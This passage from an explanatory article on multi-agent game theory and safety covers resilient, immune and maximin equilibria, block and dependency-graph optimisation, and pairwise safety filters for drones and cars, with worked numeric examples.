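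Even a high ratio can be misleading, because adding the same constant to every cost changes it. Piliouras and colleagues describe a two-agent game with one equilibrium that costs each agent 1 and another that costs each agent w, where w can be arbitrarily large. With w = 100, the price of anarchy is 100. Adding 100 to every cost leaves the agents' incentives, and therefore the equilibria, unchanged, but the ratio falls to 200/101, or about 2.

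Zero has a fixed meaning in a safety margin, but a ratio bound usually requires values that are never negative. To apply such a bound to the two robots, a designer could add 2.43 to every safety value. "Both left" would then score 2.43, "both right" 1.62 and opposite turns 0. "Both right" scores two thirds of the optimum on this scale, which is more than half, but the load still scrapes along the obstacle.

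When a safe joint policy exists, no ratio below 1 is good enough for Li and Azizan's safety value. The best possible value is then exactly 0, and any joint policy with even a slightly lower value eventually violates the requirement.

A ratio can establish safety for undiscounted margins, but only if the best margin is large enough. Suppose the margin is −c when no agent acts and M at the optimum, and that the margin plus c meets the conditions for the bound of one half. An equilibrium with margin h then satisfies h + c ≥ (M + c)/2, which gives

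h ≥ (M − c)/2

For example, suppose two pumps must keep the water in a tank below a limit. Without pumping, the water would stand 3 metres above the limit. If the pumps could bring it at most 2 metres below the limit, the bound allows an equilibrium with the water half a metre above it. If they could bring it 4 metres below, every equilibrium would leave the water at least half a metre below the limit.

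## Solution concepts that cover groups, faults and worst cases

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Two agents may still gain by changing together, one broken robot may ruin the result for everyone, and an agent that misjudges the others may do badly. Game theorists and computer scientists have defined stricter concepts for such cases, but some games have no joint policy that satisfies them, and finding one can take far more computation.

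### Groups that change together

In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed the strong equilibrium, a joint policy that no group of agents can change so that every member of the group gains. Large groups are hard to coordinate, so Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, limit the group to k agents, as they had done with Gonen in 2006. Let Jᵢ be agent i's own objective. A joint policy π is k-resilient if, whenever a group of at most k agents turns π into another joint policy π′,

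Jᵢ(π′) ≤ Jᵢ(π) for at least one agent i in the group

With k = 1 this is a Nash equilibrium. With k equal to the number of agents, it is Aumann's strong equilibrium.

Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each receives 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two receive 2 and the rest receive nothing. In every other case nobody receives anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any pair can double its payoff by switching to 1 together.

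Suppose instead that only Alice and Bob choose 1. This is a strong equilibrium, because they already receive the maximum and nobody else can earn anything while they keep choosing 1. However, if Bob and a third player, Carol, swapped choices, Carol would gain 2 at Bob's expense. Bob would refuse, but Carol might have hijacked Bob's computer. For such cases Abraham and colleagues define strong k-resilience, under which no member of the group may gain, even if other members lose. (The names vary. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) calls the weaker version "t-strong" and the stricter one "t-resilient".)

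Resilience also depends on whether the members of a group can communicate. In a simplified version of an example by Abraham and colleagues, one agent sees the result of a coin toss and another may guess it or pass. Both receive 5 for a correct guess, −5 for a wrong one and 1 for a pass. Without communication, guessing yields 0 on average, so passing is 2-resilient. If the first agent can send the second a message, both can get 5, so passing is no longer 2-resilient.

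In a team with a shared objective J, a change that benefits one agent benefits all, so the weaker and stricter versions are equivalent. A 1-resilient joint policy is person-by-person optimal, and one that the whole team cannot improve by changing together is team-optimal. The two robots that turn right together in front of the obstacle are at a Nash equilibrium, but their joint policy is not 2-resilient, because turning left together raises the safety value from −0.81 to 0.

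For larger teams, k = 2 may not be enough. If a plant is safe only when all ten agents keep their valves open, no pair of agents can restore safety once three or more valves are permanently closed. Of the 1,024 combinations of "always open" and "always closed", 969 are therefore 2-resilient, and only one of these is safe.

In a finite team, the team optimum is a k-resilient joint policy for every k. Agents with different objectives may have no such policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator −5. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But both would gain by switching to cooperation together, so no 2-resilient equilibrium exists.

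Some concepts avoid this by ignoring changes that would not last. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) studies the semi-strong equilibrium, which counts a group's change only if no member would then want to depart from it alone. Mutual defection is a semi-strong equilibrium because a joint switch to cooperation does not count, since either player would then defect. In a team, this weaker test adds no equilibria. If a group can raise J at all, its best joint change raises J, and no member could then raise it further alone.

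Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete even for symmetric two-player games, according to the review of earlier work in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026). With three players, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. These are worst-case results. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) gives an algorithm that typically runs in polynomial time after small random changes to the payoffs, and notes that finding a strong equilibrium is then easier than finding a Nash equilibrium.

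*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* looks for the joint strategy that minimizes the largest average gain any group could get by deviating. Such a minimum always exists, but finding it is NP-hard. In a team, the largest average gain is the distance from the team optimum. This distance is 0.81 for the robots that turn right together.

### Agents that fail

Resilience concerns agents who change because they expect to gain. A broken or hacked agent may act against its own objective, and the designer then needs to know what happens to the others. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern call a joint policy π t-immune if, whenever at most t agents turn it into some π′,

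Jᵢ(π′) ≥ Jᵢ(π) for every agent i that did not change

Halpern gives an example of an equilibrium that is vulnerable to a single fault. If all n agents stay at a bargaining table, each receives 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave receive 1 and those who stay receive 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k and gives everyone the highest possible payoff, but it is not 1-immune, because one departure reduces every other agent's payoff from 2 to 0.

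This matters more as the group grows. Suppose each agent leaves by accident with probability 1%. With 100 agents, one that stays expects only 2 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.74, which is less than the 1 it would receive by leaving. Leaving becomes the better choice once there are 70 agents. Having everyone leave is immune to any number of faults, but it gives each agent half of what it would receive if everyone stayed.

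Under Li and Azizan's safety value, staying safe forever earns the highest possible value, 0. A safe joint policy is therefore t-immune exactly when the team stays safe no matter what any t of its members do. The robots that turn left together are not 1-immune, since a fault in one robot can lower the value to −2.43.

A joint policy can be immune without being safe. If the two robots turn opposite ways, they are already at the worst possible value, so their joint policy is 1-immune. When no joint policy is both safe and 1-immune, as with these robots, the designer may have to change the machinery. For example, if a tank has two drains and either is enough to keep it below its limit, keeping both open is safe and 1-immune.

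A joint policy is (k, t)-robust if it is t-immune and remains k-resilient no matter what up to t other agents do. A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust. Halpern notes that for any other values of k and t, some games have no robust equilibrium.

Agents can sometimes reach such an equilibrium with the help of a mediator, a trusted party that passes information between them. In the problem of Byzantine agreement, a general wants all loyal soldiers to make the same decision, but some soldiers may be traitors. If the general is loyal, that decision must be the one the general prefers. This is easy with a mediator, because the general tells the mediator this preference and the mediator passes it to every soldier. A central computer could play this role for a team of robots, but the team would then depend on it.

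Abraham and colleagues work out when the agents can replace any such mediator by exchanging messages. The last column gives the size of the smallest team that suffices when one agent may deviate for gain and another may do anything (k = t = 1).

| What the agents have | Condition on the number of agents n | Smallest team |
|---|---|---|
| private messages | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
| private messages, known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
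| broadcasts, if a small gain from deviating is acceptable | n > 2k + 2t | 5 |
| cryptography, if a small gain is acceptable | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys, if a small gain is acceptable | n > k + t | 3 |

*Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) applies robustness to computer networks. One person may control both a laptop and a phone, which count as separate players in a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium may also rely on the threat of punishing a cheater regardless of the effect on everyone else, so a single faulty device can block the whole network. Brenguier's definition of immunity is more flexible because the other agents may lose up to a chosen amount r.

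Brenguier considers games that go on forever, where each player's payoff is its long-run average. If players can randomize and remember the past, no algorithm can always decide whether a robust equilibrium exists, even for three players with k = 1 and t = 0. If they cannot randomize, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

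### Guarantees that hold whatever the others do

An agent that can predict nothing about the others can still choose the action with the best worst case. Its maximin safety level is the highest expected payoff that it can guarantee:

max over s of min over a₋ᵢ of Uᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ)

Here s is a choice of action, possibly random, and a₋ᵢ lists the others' actions. ("Safety" refers to the agent's payoff and has nothing to do with safety margins.)

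Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, compares this guarantee with what the agent would get at a Nash equilibrium. The starting point is a game due to Aumann, with player 1's payoff listed first:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Player 1 plays bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

At the only equilibrium, both players choose by tossing a fair coin, and each averages 3. But if player 2 always plays right, player 1 averages only 2 by tossing the coin. Player 1 can guarantee the equilibrium average of 3, whatever player 2 does, by playing top three quarters of the time.

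Tennenholtz proves that a player's maximin strategy guarantees the player's Nash equilibrium payoff in every game with two players and two actions each, provided that the maximin strategy is random, no action dominates another, and a player's two actions never give equal payoffs against the same opposing action. At an equilibrium where player 1 randomizes, player 2 must randomize so that both of player 1's actions are equally good. An attacker minimizing player 1's payoff must do the same, because player 1 would otherwise pick the better action. Only one mixture does this, so player 2 plays the same mixture at equilibrium as an attacker would, and player 1 gets the same payoff in both cases.

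If the maximin choice is not random, the guaranteed payoff can be lower than the equilibrium payoff. Tennenholtz gives a game where the guaranteed payoff is 50 and the payoff in the only equilibrium is 52.

A strategy that only matches an equilibrium's value is also hard to recommend if the equilibrium is poor. The two robots at the obstacle have a third equilibrium, in which each turns left with probability 0.4. Its expected safety value is −1.458, which is also the most that either robot can guarantee. In this equilibrium, the robots do worse than if both turned right, and they pass the obstacle safely only 16% of the time. Maximin reasoning does not help a team whose members have to choose the same action.

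Piliouras and colleagues prove a similar result for larger groups. Suppose ten agents each choose one of two identical servers, and an agent's cost is the number of agents on its server. Five agents on each server is an equilibrium, with a cost of 5 per agent. It is also an equilibrium for every agent to toss a coin, which gives each an expected cost of 5.5. An agent could keep its expected cost to 5.5 even if the other nine were attacking it, so in the coin-toss equilibrium the agents gain nothing from their common interest in spreading out.

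The result holds for any number of agents and identical servers, and for costs that grow as any power of the load from 1 upwards, as long as the attackers randomize independently. If the cost is the square of the load, the coin-tossing equilibrium has a cost of 32.5, compared with 25 for an even split. Attackers who coordinate can raise the cost to 50.5 by all choosing the same random server. Piliouras and colleagues also show that equilibria of this kind are typically unstable in potential games, so agents that adjust their behaviour gradually tend to leave them.

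The guarantee can be valuable when an agent has many unpredictable neighbours. In one of Tennenholtz's examples, many agents send messages over two lines, and the users of each line share its capacity equally. The slower line is α times as fast as the other, with α at least one half. An agent that picks the faster line with probability α/(1 + α) gets at least 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff as the number of agents grows, whatever the others do. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid, an agent can guarantee itself only about 37% of its equilibrium payoff.

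### Shared signals and harmful alliances

In a correlated equilibrium, a signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. Let p(a) be the probability that the signal recommends the joint action a. For every agent i, recommended action aᵢ and alternative aᵢ′, the definition requires

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) Uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

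where both sums run over the others' actions a₋ᵢ.

For example, suppose two agents share the communication lines, which are worth 1 and 0.8 to a sole user. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent's expected payoff is 0.67. If a coin toss instead assigns one agent to each line, each agent's expected payoff is 0.9, and neither would gain by switching to the other's line.

These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming can find the best correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. For a team, this is the team optimum. But the table has an entry for every joint action, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. A signal also does not remove poor equilibria. For example, if the signal is always "turn right" for both robots, neither gains by disobeying it.

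A weaker version, coarse correlated equilibrium, only requires that no agent would gain by committing to a fixed action before receiving the signal. Many learning rules lead to such equilibria, but Piliouras and colleagues construct some in which agents play only actions that are worse than an alternative whatever the other agents do.

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) studies agents who might harm others even without gaining from it. In a strong secure equilibrium, no group can make an outsider worse off without making at least one of its own members worse off. Suppose three traders, A, B and C, exchange goods indefinitely and sometimes pass them on for one another. If C helps A cheat B, B stops trading with both. A still gains overall, but C loses a trading partner and gets nothing in return, so C has no reason to help.

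Brice considers games on graphs in which the states that recur forever determine who wins. Deciding whether a strong secure equilibrium with given results exists is PSPACE-complete in the simplest version. When a separate automaton describes each player's goal, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so solving it provably takes exponential time in the worst case.

In a team with a shared objective, every joint policy is a strong secure equilibrium, even one that leads to a crash, because nobody can harm a teammate without suffering the same loss. The concept becomes useful when some agents may be hostile. Brice models a hostile agent as one that always wins, so nothing can deter it. If either robot at the obstacle might be hostile, turning left together is no longer a strong secure equilibrium.

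### The case for Nash equilibrium

Despite these gaps, Nash equilibrium has three advantages. First, Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players may randomize. Strong and robust equilibria are not guaranteed to exist. Guaranteed existence is less of an advantage for a team, because a team optimum always exists too.

Second, a Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing. An agent that expects the others to follow their equilibrium strategies gains nothing by changing its own, so the agents need no contract or referee. This matters when vehicles from competing companies share a road and each company can reprogram its own. Tennenholtz, who argues for maximin guarantees when designing agents, still calls Nash equilibrium "the most powerful concept for action prediction".

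Halpern objects that players who meet only once may not know which of several equilibria the others have in mind. A designer who installs every agent's policy avoids this problem, but the agents then cannot choose to deviate, so a self-enforcing equilibrium adds little.

For a team under one designer, the most important advantage is therefore the third, that the designer can check an equilibrium one agent at a time. Once the designer has computed the safety value of a joint policy for ten agents with five actions each, the check takes 40 comparisons per state. It ignores the 1,013 possible groups of two or more agents, and checking those too would take far more computation. A failed check identifies an agent that can improve the result and the action that agent should take instead.

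## Choosing how much joint optimisation to pay for

A designer does not have to choose between checking agents one at a time and searching all joint actions. In a block update, a small group of agents changes together while the rest stay fixed, so single-agent and all-agent updates are the two ends of a scale. If n agents with C actions each form fixed blocks of k agents, one round examines

(n/k) × Cᵏ

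joint actions per state. Li and Azizan's convergence proof still applies, because each block can take the place of a single agent with Cᵏ actions. The team then stops at a joint policy that no block can improve by changing alone.

The table gives these numbers for 12 agents with 5 actions each, along with the computation needed to check every pair or every triple. The last column shows what each option achieves in a larger version of the plant with tanks. This version has twelve valves, each open or closed, and is safe only if all are open. Each agent starts with "always open" or "always closed" and keeps its current action in a tie.

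| Agents that change together | Joint actions examined per state | Pairs covered, out of 66 | Valve starts that lead to safety, out of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| each agent alone | 60 | 0 | 13 |
| fixed blocks of 2 | 150 | 6 | 19 |
| fixed blocks of 3 | 500 | 12 | 29 |
| fixed blocks of 4 | 1,875 | 18 | 46 |
| fixed blocks of 6 | 31,250 | 30 | 127 |
| every pair | 1,650 | 66 | 79 |
| every triple | 27,500 | 66 | 299 |
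| all 12 agents | 244,140,625 | 66 | 4,096 |

Optimising over fixed blocks rules out only improvements by agents in the same block, so two robots in different blocks can still be stuck in front of an obstacle, just as they would be under single-agent updates. Checking every pair of agents takes less computation than using fixed blocks of four, and it finds any improvement two agents can make, so a joint policy that passes is 2-resilient. But it misses improvements that require three or more agents to change together, some of which blocks of four would find.

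The designer can also spread the pair check over several rounds. With a round-robin schedule, twelve agents can pair up over 11 rounds so that every two agents meet exactly once. Each round involves checking 150 joint actions, so 11 rounds involve 1,650, the same as checking every pair at once. The team has to continue until 11 rounds in a row bring no change.

Larger blocks strengthen the guarantee, but they do not improve every run. Jointly optimising a block may select a combination that suits the other agents' current choices but leads the team to a worse equilibrium than single-agent updates would have reached. Only a joint search over all agents rules this out.

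### When each agent affects only a few others

In many systems, each agent directly affects only a few others. A traffic signal, for example, mostly affects the neighbouring junctions. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, use this structure to find the team optimum without searching all joint actions. They start from a coordination graph, a network that links two agents if the team's score has a term that depends on both their actions:

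Q(x, u) = sum over linked pairs (i, j) of Qᵢⱼ(x, uᵢ, uⱼ)

Here Q is the expected total reward if the team plays u in state x and then follows its current joint policy. A second network, the action dependency graph, shows which earlier agents' choices each agent sees before choosing. An agent's policy gives an action for every combination of choices it might see, as in Bertsekas's version of policy iteration that reaches the optimum. The joint policy is locally optimal if each of these actions is the best available, given how the later agents would respond.

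If no agent sees any other's choice, a locally optimal joint policy is only a Nash equilibrium. If every agent sees all earlier choices, as in Bertsekas's version, a locally optimal policy is team-optimal, but finding it takes more computation than a direct search. Ding and colleagues prove that agents can see fewer choices and still reach team optimality, if each agent i sees the choice of every earlier agent that has a link to i or to any agent after i. Only these earlier choices affect the part of the score that involves i and the agents after it, so they can respond optimally without knowing the other earlier choices.

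Their example has three agents in a line, each choosing 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if all choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1, and both are equilibria. Suppose agents 2 and 3 each see and copy the choice of the agent before them. If all are choosing 1, agent 1 can switch to 0 knowing the others will follow, so the team earns 2.

If agents 1 and 3 instead choose first, without seeing each other's choices, and agent 2 sees both, the team can stay at 1.2. If agent 1 switched, agent 2 would follow but agent 3 would not. This order fails the theorem's condition because agents 1 and 3 are both linked to agent 2, which chooses later, but agent 3 does not see agent 1's choice.

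The savings can be large. If 12 agents with 5 actions each form a line, the first agent compares 5 actions, and each of the others compares 5 actions for each of its predecessor's 5 possible choices. The total is 280 comparisons per state, which is fewer than fixed blocks of three require, and the result is team-optimal. If the agents form a ring instead, they need 1,280 comparisons per state.

The order in which the agents choose can matter even more. If 11 agents are each linked only to a central agent, the team needs 280 comparisons when the central agent chooses first and 305,175,780 when it chooses last. Finding the best order is NP-complete in general, so Ding and colleagues choose the order with a greedy rule.

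The theorem does not apply to the safety value, which is a minimum, not a sum. In the plant with 12 valves, no agent affects another's tank. If the team's score were the sum of the tanks' margins, the coordination graph would have no links and every equilibrium would be team-optimal. Because the score is the smallest margin, the agents can get stuck with their valves closed. Even for rewards, the graph has to cover all later steps as well as the present one. Two robots in separate aisles may have no effect on each other now but compete for the same loading bay a minute later.

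In one-step games on stars, rings, trees and meshes, sparse and full dependency graphs both led to the optimum, while teams without dependencies often stopped at worse equilibria. The benefit was much smaller in a simulation of nine traffic signals, where each signal had information only about its own junction. In the combat game StarCraft II, adding a sparse graph to a standard learning method improved its results, but adding a full graph made them worse. Ding and colleagues suggest that full graphs need more training data. Adding dependencies can make a learned policy worse, even though it strengthens the guarantee for an exact one.

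### When agents see only part of the team

Li and Azizan let every agent see the full state, which becomes impractical in a large network. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) limits each agent to seeing the agents within κ links of it. The paper studies networks in which an agent's next state depends on its own action, its own state and its neighbours' states. Each agent estimates its future reward from nearby states and actions, then shifts probability towards the actions that help its neighbourhood. The computation grows with the size of a neighbourhood instead of the whole network.

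They prove that some joint policy of this kind falls short of the best centralized one by at most

constant × 1/(κ + 1)^μ

The exponent μ is larger when agents influence their neighbours less. Widening each agent's view from one link to three links halves the bound when μ = 1 and quarters it when μ = 2. A separate theorem shows that localized policy iteration itself comes within a similar distance of the optimum.

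These results hold only under strong conditions. The discount factor must be below 0.8, which Zhang and colleagues believe is only an artefact of the proof, and the agents must influence one another only weakly. The objective must also include a bonus for acting randomly, large enough to make the optimal policy almost uniformly random. With eight agents and two actions each, the conditions imply that an agent's preferred action is at most about 0.2% more likely than the other. The small gap is therefore measured against a centralized policy that also acts almost at random, so the results don't help when agents must coordinate, such as when two robots must both turn left.

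The experiments suggest that the method works under weaker conditions. Agents in a line had to protect themselves against something spreading through the network, such as a disease. Protection lowered an agent's score and often failed, so agents did better by acting while the threat was still some distance away. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a much smaller bonus for randomness, agents that could see further still achieved a higher total score, though they took longer to learn.

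*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) considers a coordinator with many identical agents, such as a server managing a fleet of robots. At each step the coordinator sees the states of only k randomly chosen agents. The method alternates between improving the coordinator's policy and improving the policy that all the other agents share. It converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order 1/√k, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the coordinator has to see four times as many agents to halve the error.

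This error measures how much the team could still gain if only the coordinator's policy or only the shared policy changed, not the distance from the team optimum. Even if the coordinator sees every agent, the guarantee is only a Nash equilibrium.

The constants also matter. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.9, each agent has 10 states and the coordinator has 5 actions. The total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, but with a sample of k = 100 agents the theorem allows an error of about 274. Reducing that error to 1 would require sampling about nine million agents. The theorem therefore shows how the error shrinks as the sample grows, but a designer cannot use it to choose how many robots to sample in a typical fleet.

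### Reaching the optimum by exploring

A team can reach the optimum even if its agents never see one another's actions. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) gives an algorithm in which each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own costs. The agents keep their policies nearly fixed for a long phase, so that each can estimate its cost and its best responses. At the end of the phase, each agent compares its estimated cost with the lowest from recent phases. If the cost is about as low, the agent rarely tries a random policy, and otherwise it does so more often.

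Noise can also move agents out of a bad equilibrium, but here the amount of noise depends on how well the team is doing. The team therefore leaves poor joint policies quickly and good ones slowly. The designer can make the long-run probability that the team is at the optimum as close to 1 as desired, but this requires long phases, a long memory of past costs and very little exploration when the agents are satisfied.

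Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the algorithm on two agents with two states and two actions each, which gives 16 joint policies. One of these is optimal and three are worse equilibria. Each phase lasted 10,000 steps. When satisfied agents explored with probability 0.05, the team was at the optimum 63.8% of the time. When they explored with probability 0.001, it was there 97.2% of the time.

The drawback is that the proof relies on all the agents happening to pick their parts of the optimum in the same phase. Suppose there are 12 agents with 5 actions each, one state and one optimal joint action. If all the agents choose at random, the chance of hitting the optimum is 1 in 244,140,625 per phase, so the expected number of phases equals the number of joint actions in a full search. At 10,000 steps per phase and 1,000 steps per second, this would take about 77 years. Best responses can shorten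 the wait, but the guarantee does not depend on them.

If the designer knows a cost threshold that only the optimum meets, the agents can use it as a fixed target and will settle at the optimum with probability 1. A safety requirement suggests such a target, because a joint policy that stays safe forever has a safety value of 0. But the theorem covers only costs that add up over time, and the search, like log-linear learning, should be run in a simulator.

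### Safe pairs and unsafe teams

For collision avoidance, a designer can compute a safe set for two agents and apply it to every pair in the team. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) do this for drones and air taxis in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*. For each relative state of two vehicles, they compute V, the largest minimum distance the pair can maintain if both cooperate. The pair is safe if V is at least the required distance r. For air taxis, the calculation has five state variables and took less than an hour on a graphics processor. One calculation is enough for all pairs of identical vehicles.

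A safety filter then changes the actions proposed by the vehicles' learned policies as little as possible while limiting how fast V − r can shrink. Meng and colleagues limit the slack in a shared budget in the same way.

The filter can fail when a third vehicle is involved. Suppose a car has broken down on a single-lane road, and two others are approaching it at 10 metres per second. The centres of any two cars must stay at least 4 metres apart. The nearer car is 14 metres away and can stop in 6.25 metres. The further car is 19 metres away and needs 12.5 metres because its brakes are weaker.

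Any two of the three cars can be kept safe. Either moving car can stop in time to avoid the broken-down one, and the two moving cars can stay apart if the nearer one keeps going. But to keep all three safe, the nearer car has to stop at least 4 metres from the broken-down car, and the further one cannot stop more than 6.5 metres from it. That leaves the moving cars at most 2.5 metres apart, which is too close, so no joint action keeps all three cars safe.

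Control theorists call a state a leaky corner if it lies in the safe set of every pair of vehicles but outside the largest safe set of the whole team. Checking only pairs therefore overestimates the team's safe set and can certify an unsafe state as safe. Finding the leaky corners requires analysing all the vehicles together, which soon takes too much computation as the team grows.

Choi and colleagues propose a more conservative condition. Every pair that includes vehicle i must be safe, and at most one other vehicle may be so close that it needs i's cooperation to avoid a collision. Vehicle i can then coordinate with that vehicle while the rest avoid i on their own. The three cars correctly fail this condition, because the other two both depend on what the nearer car does. But the condition protects only vehicle i, since the other vehicles may still come into conflict with one another as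 they take evasive action.

Their full method therefore trains the vehicles to avoid crowded situations. During training, a vehicle incurs a penalty for approaching others only if at least two of them are within a set range, which is 1 metre for drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart. If a conflict still occurs, each vehicle's filter deals with the most urgent neighbour.

The method was trained with four drones and had no near-collisions in simulations with eight. Two other methods had drones too close together in about 9% of the recorded data. Three real drones using the method finished their course in 12.95 seconds, compared with 25.29 seconds for a policy trained without the filter. That policy flew one drone into a situation where the filter made it miss a waypoint, so it had to go round again.

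The air taxis were harder to keep apart because they cannot stop in the air. When eight of them merged into one corridor, the new method cut the share of near-collisions to 0.021%, from 0.055% with training that ignored safety. At a crossing with 16 air taxis, the shares were almost the same, 0.058% and 0.056%, though the new method was a third faster. So a filter that guarantees safety for pairs still let some vehicles in a larger group come too close.

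### Testing agents that different companies build

No single designer can evaluate the joint policy if competing companies keep their agents' designs secret. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, ask whether a regulator can instead publish a few reference agents and let each company test its own agents against them. Testing only whether an agent is safe together with the reference agents is not enough.

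They show this with a line of cars that differ in how hard they brake and how quickly they react. Suppose all the cars drive at 20 metres per second with gaps of 20 metres. If the car in front makes an emergency stop, the car behind needs the distances below.

| Car | Reaction time | Braking | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.2 s | 5 m/s² | 44 m |
| A | 0.9 s | 5 m/s² | 58 m |
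| B | 0.9 s | 8 m/s² | 43 m |

Cars A and B come from different companies, and each passes the obvious test of being safe both ahead of and behind the reference car. But if A follows B, the two can still collide when B brakes. B stops 25 metres after it starts to brake, which leaves A 45 metres to stop, and A needs 58.

Li and colleagues call an agent future-proof if adding it to any compatible group that includes the reference agents leaves the group compatible. Future-proof agents are therefore safe with one another even if nobody has tested them together. In the example, if no car can brake harder than 10 m/s², a future-proof car must brake no harder than the reference car and stop within 44 metres. A company can check this by measuring the smallest gap when its car drives ahead of the reference car and behind it, and cars A and B both fail this check.

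Adding reference agents makes the obvious test harder to pass but lets more agents be future-proof. If the regulator adds car A as a second reference, car B no longer passes the obvious test, because A cannot follow B safely. But a car can now take up to 58 metres to stop and still be future-proof. Each new reference agent settles more of the convention everyone must follow, much like a decision to drive on the left.

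A test that never accepts an unsuitable agent may have to reject suitable ones. Li and colleagues simulated warehouse robots with 256 rules for giving way. Only 38 worked when all the robots used the same rule, and no compatible group contained more than five rules. The simulation recorded only whether robots collided or ran out of time, so every rule that was compatible with the reference rules gave the same result. Unless the reference rules belonged to a single largest possible group, a test that never accepted an unsuitable rule had to reject every rule. Recording the robots' full paths could help tell the rules apart.

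### The order of decisions

A designer should look at the problem's structure before choosing joint optimisation. If the objective meets Radner's conditions, including convexity and smoothness, single-agent updates are enough. If it is a sum of terms that each involve two agents, an action dependency graph may give the optimum with modest computation. Safety objectives seldom fit either case, but their structure can still help the designer decide which agents to put in the same block. If 12 robots carry six loads in pairs, making each pair a block removes the most obvious coordination failures and requires evaluating 150 joint actions per state. Pairing the robots at random would require the same computation but would probably separate most of the partners.

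Once the blocks are fixed, the designer has to decide how many initial policies and agent orders to try. Trying more of them can be a better use of computation than optimising larger groups. For the 12 valves with two settings each, a round of single-agent updates examines 24 joint actions per state, and checking every triple examines 1,760. Leaving out the evaluation of the extra joint policies, one round with triples takes about as much computation as a round of single-agent updates from each of 73 random starts. At least one of those 73 starts leads to safety about 21% of the time, compared with 7% for one random start with triples. The team can also combine the safe sets from different runs.

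The designer then has to evaluate the final joint policy with all the agents present. For the three cars, this would reveal a margin of −1.5 metres or worse, which checking the cars in pairs would miss. The evaluation should cover the policy the agents will use, including any filter that changes their actions, and the designer has to repeat it when a software update changes an agent.

Outside the resulting safe set, the team needs a fallback. Warehouse robots can often stop, but an air taxi in forward flight has to keep moving. Choi and colleagues expect each air taxi to need its own fallback in case central traffic control fails. Fallbacks also need joint evaluation, since a car that stops to protect itself may leave the car behind it no room. In states from which the team can't return to safety, a fallback can only reduce the harm.

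No method will find the largest safe set exactly, so the designer has to decide which kind of error to accept. If the set is too small, the team takes detours, such as the 15 extra steps between the warehouse shelves. If the designer certifies an unsafe state as safe, the team may crash. Suppose a crash would stop work for 150,000 steps. A shortcut that saves 15 steps is worthwhile only if fewer than one use in 10,000 ends in a crash, even before counting injuries.

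An overcautious safe set is also easier to correct than a wrongly certified state. The team keeps working while the designer looks for a larger set, but a wrongly certified state may go unnoticed until an accident. A small safe set still carries risk, because disturbances push the team out of it more often and the fallback then has to take over. When the evaluation leaves a state in doubt, it is still better to exclude that state and use any spare computation to enlarge the set.
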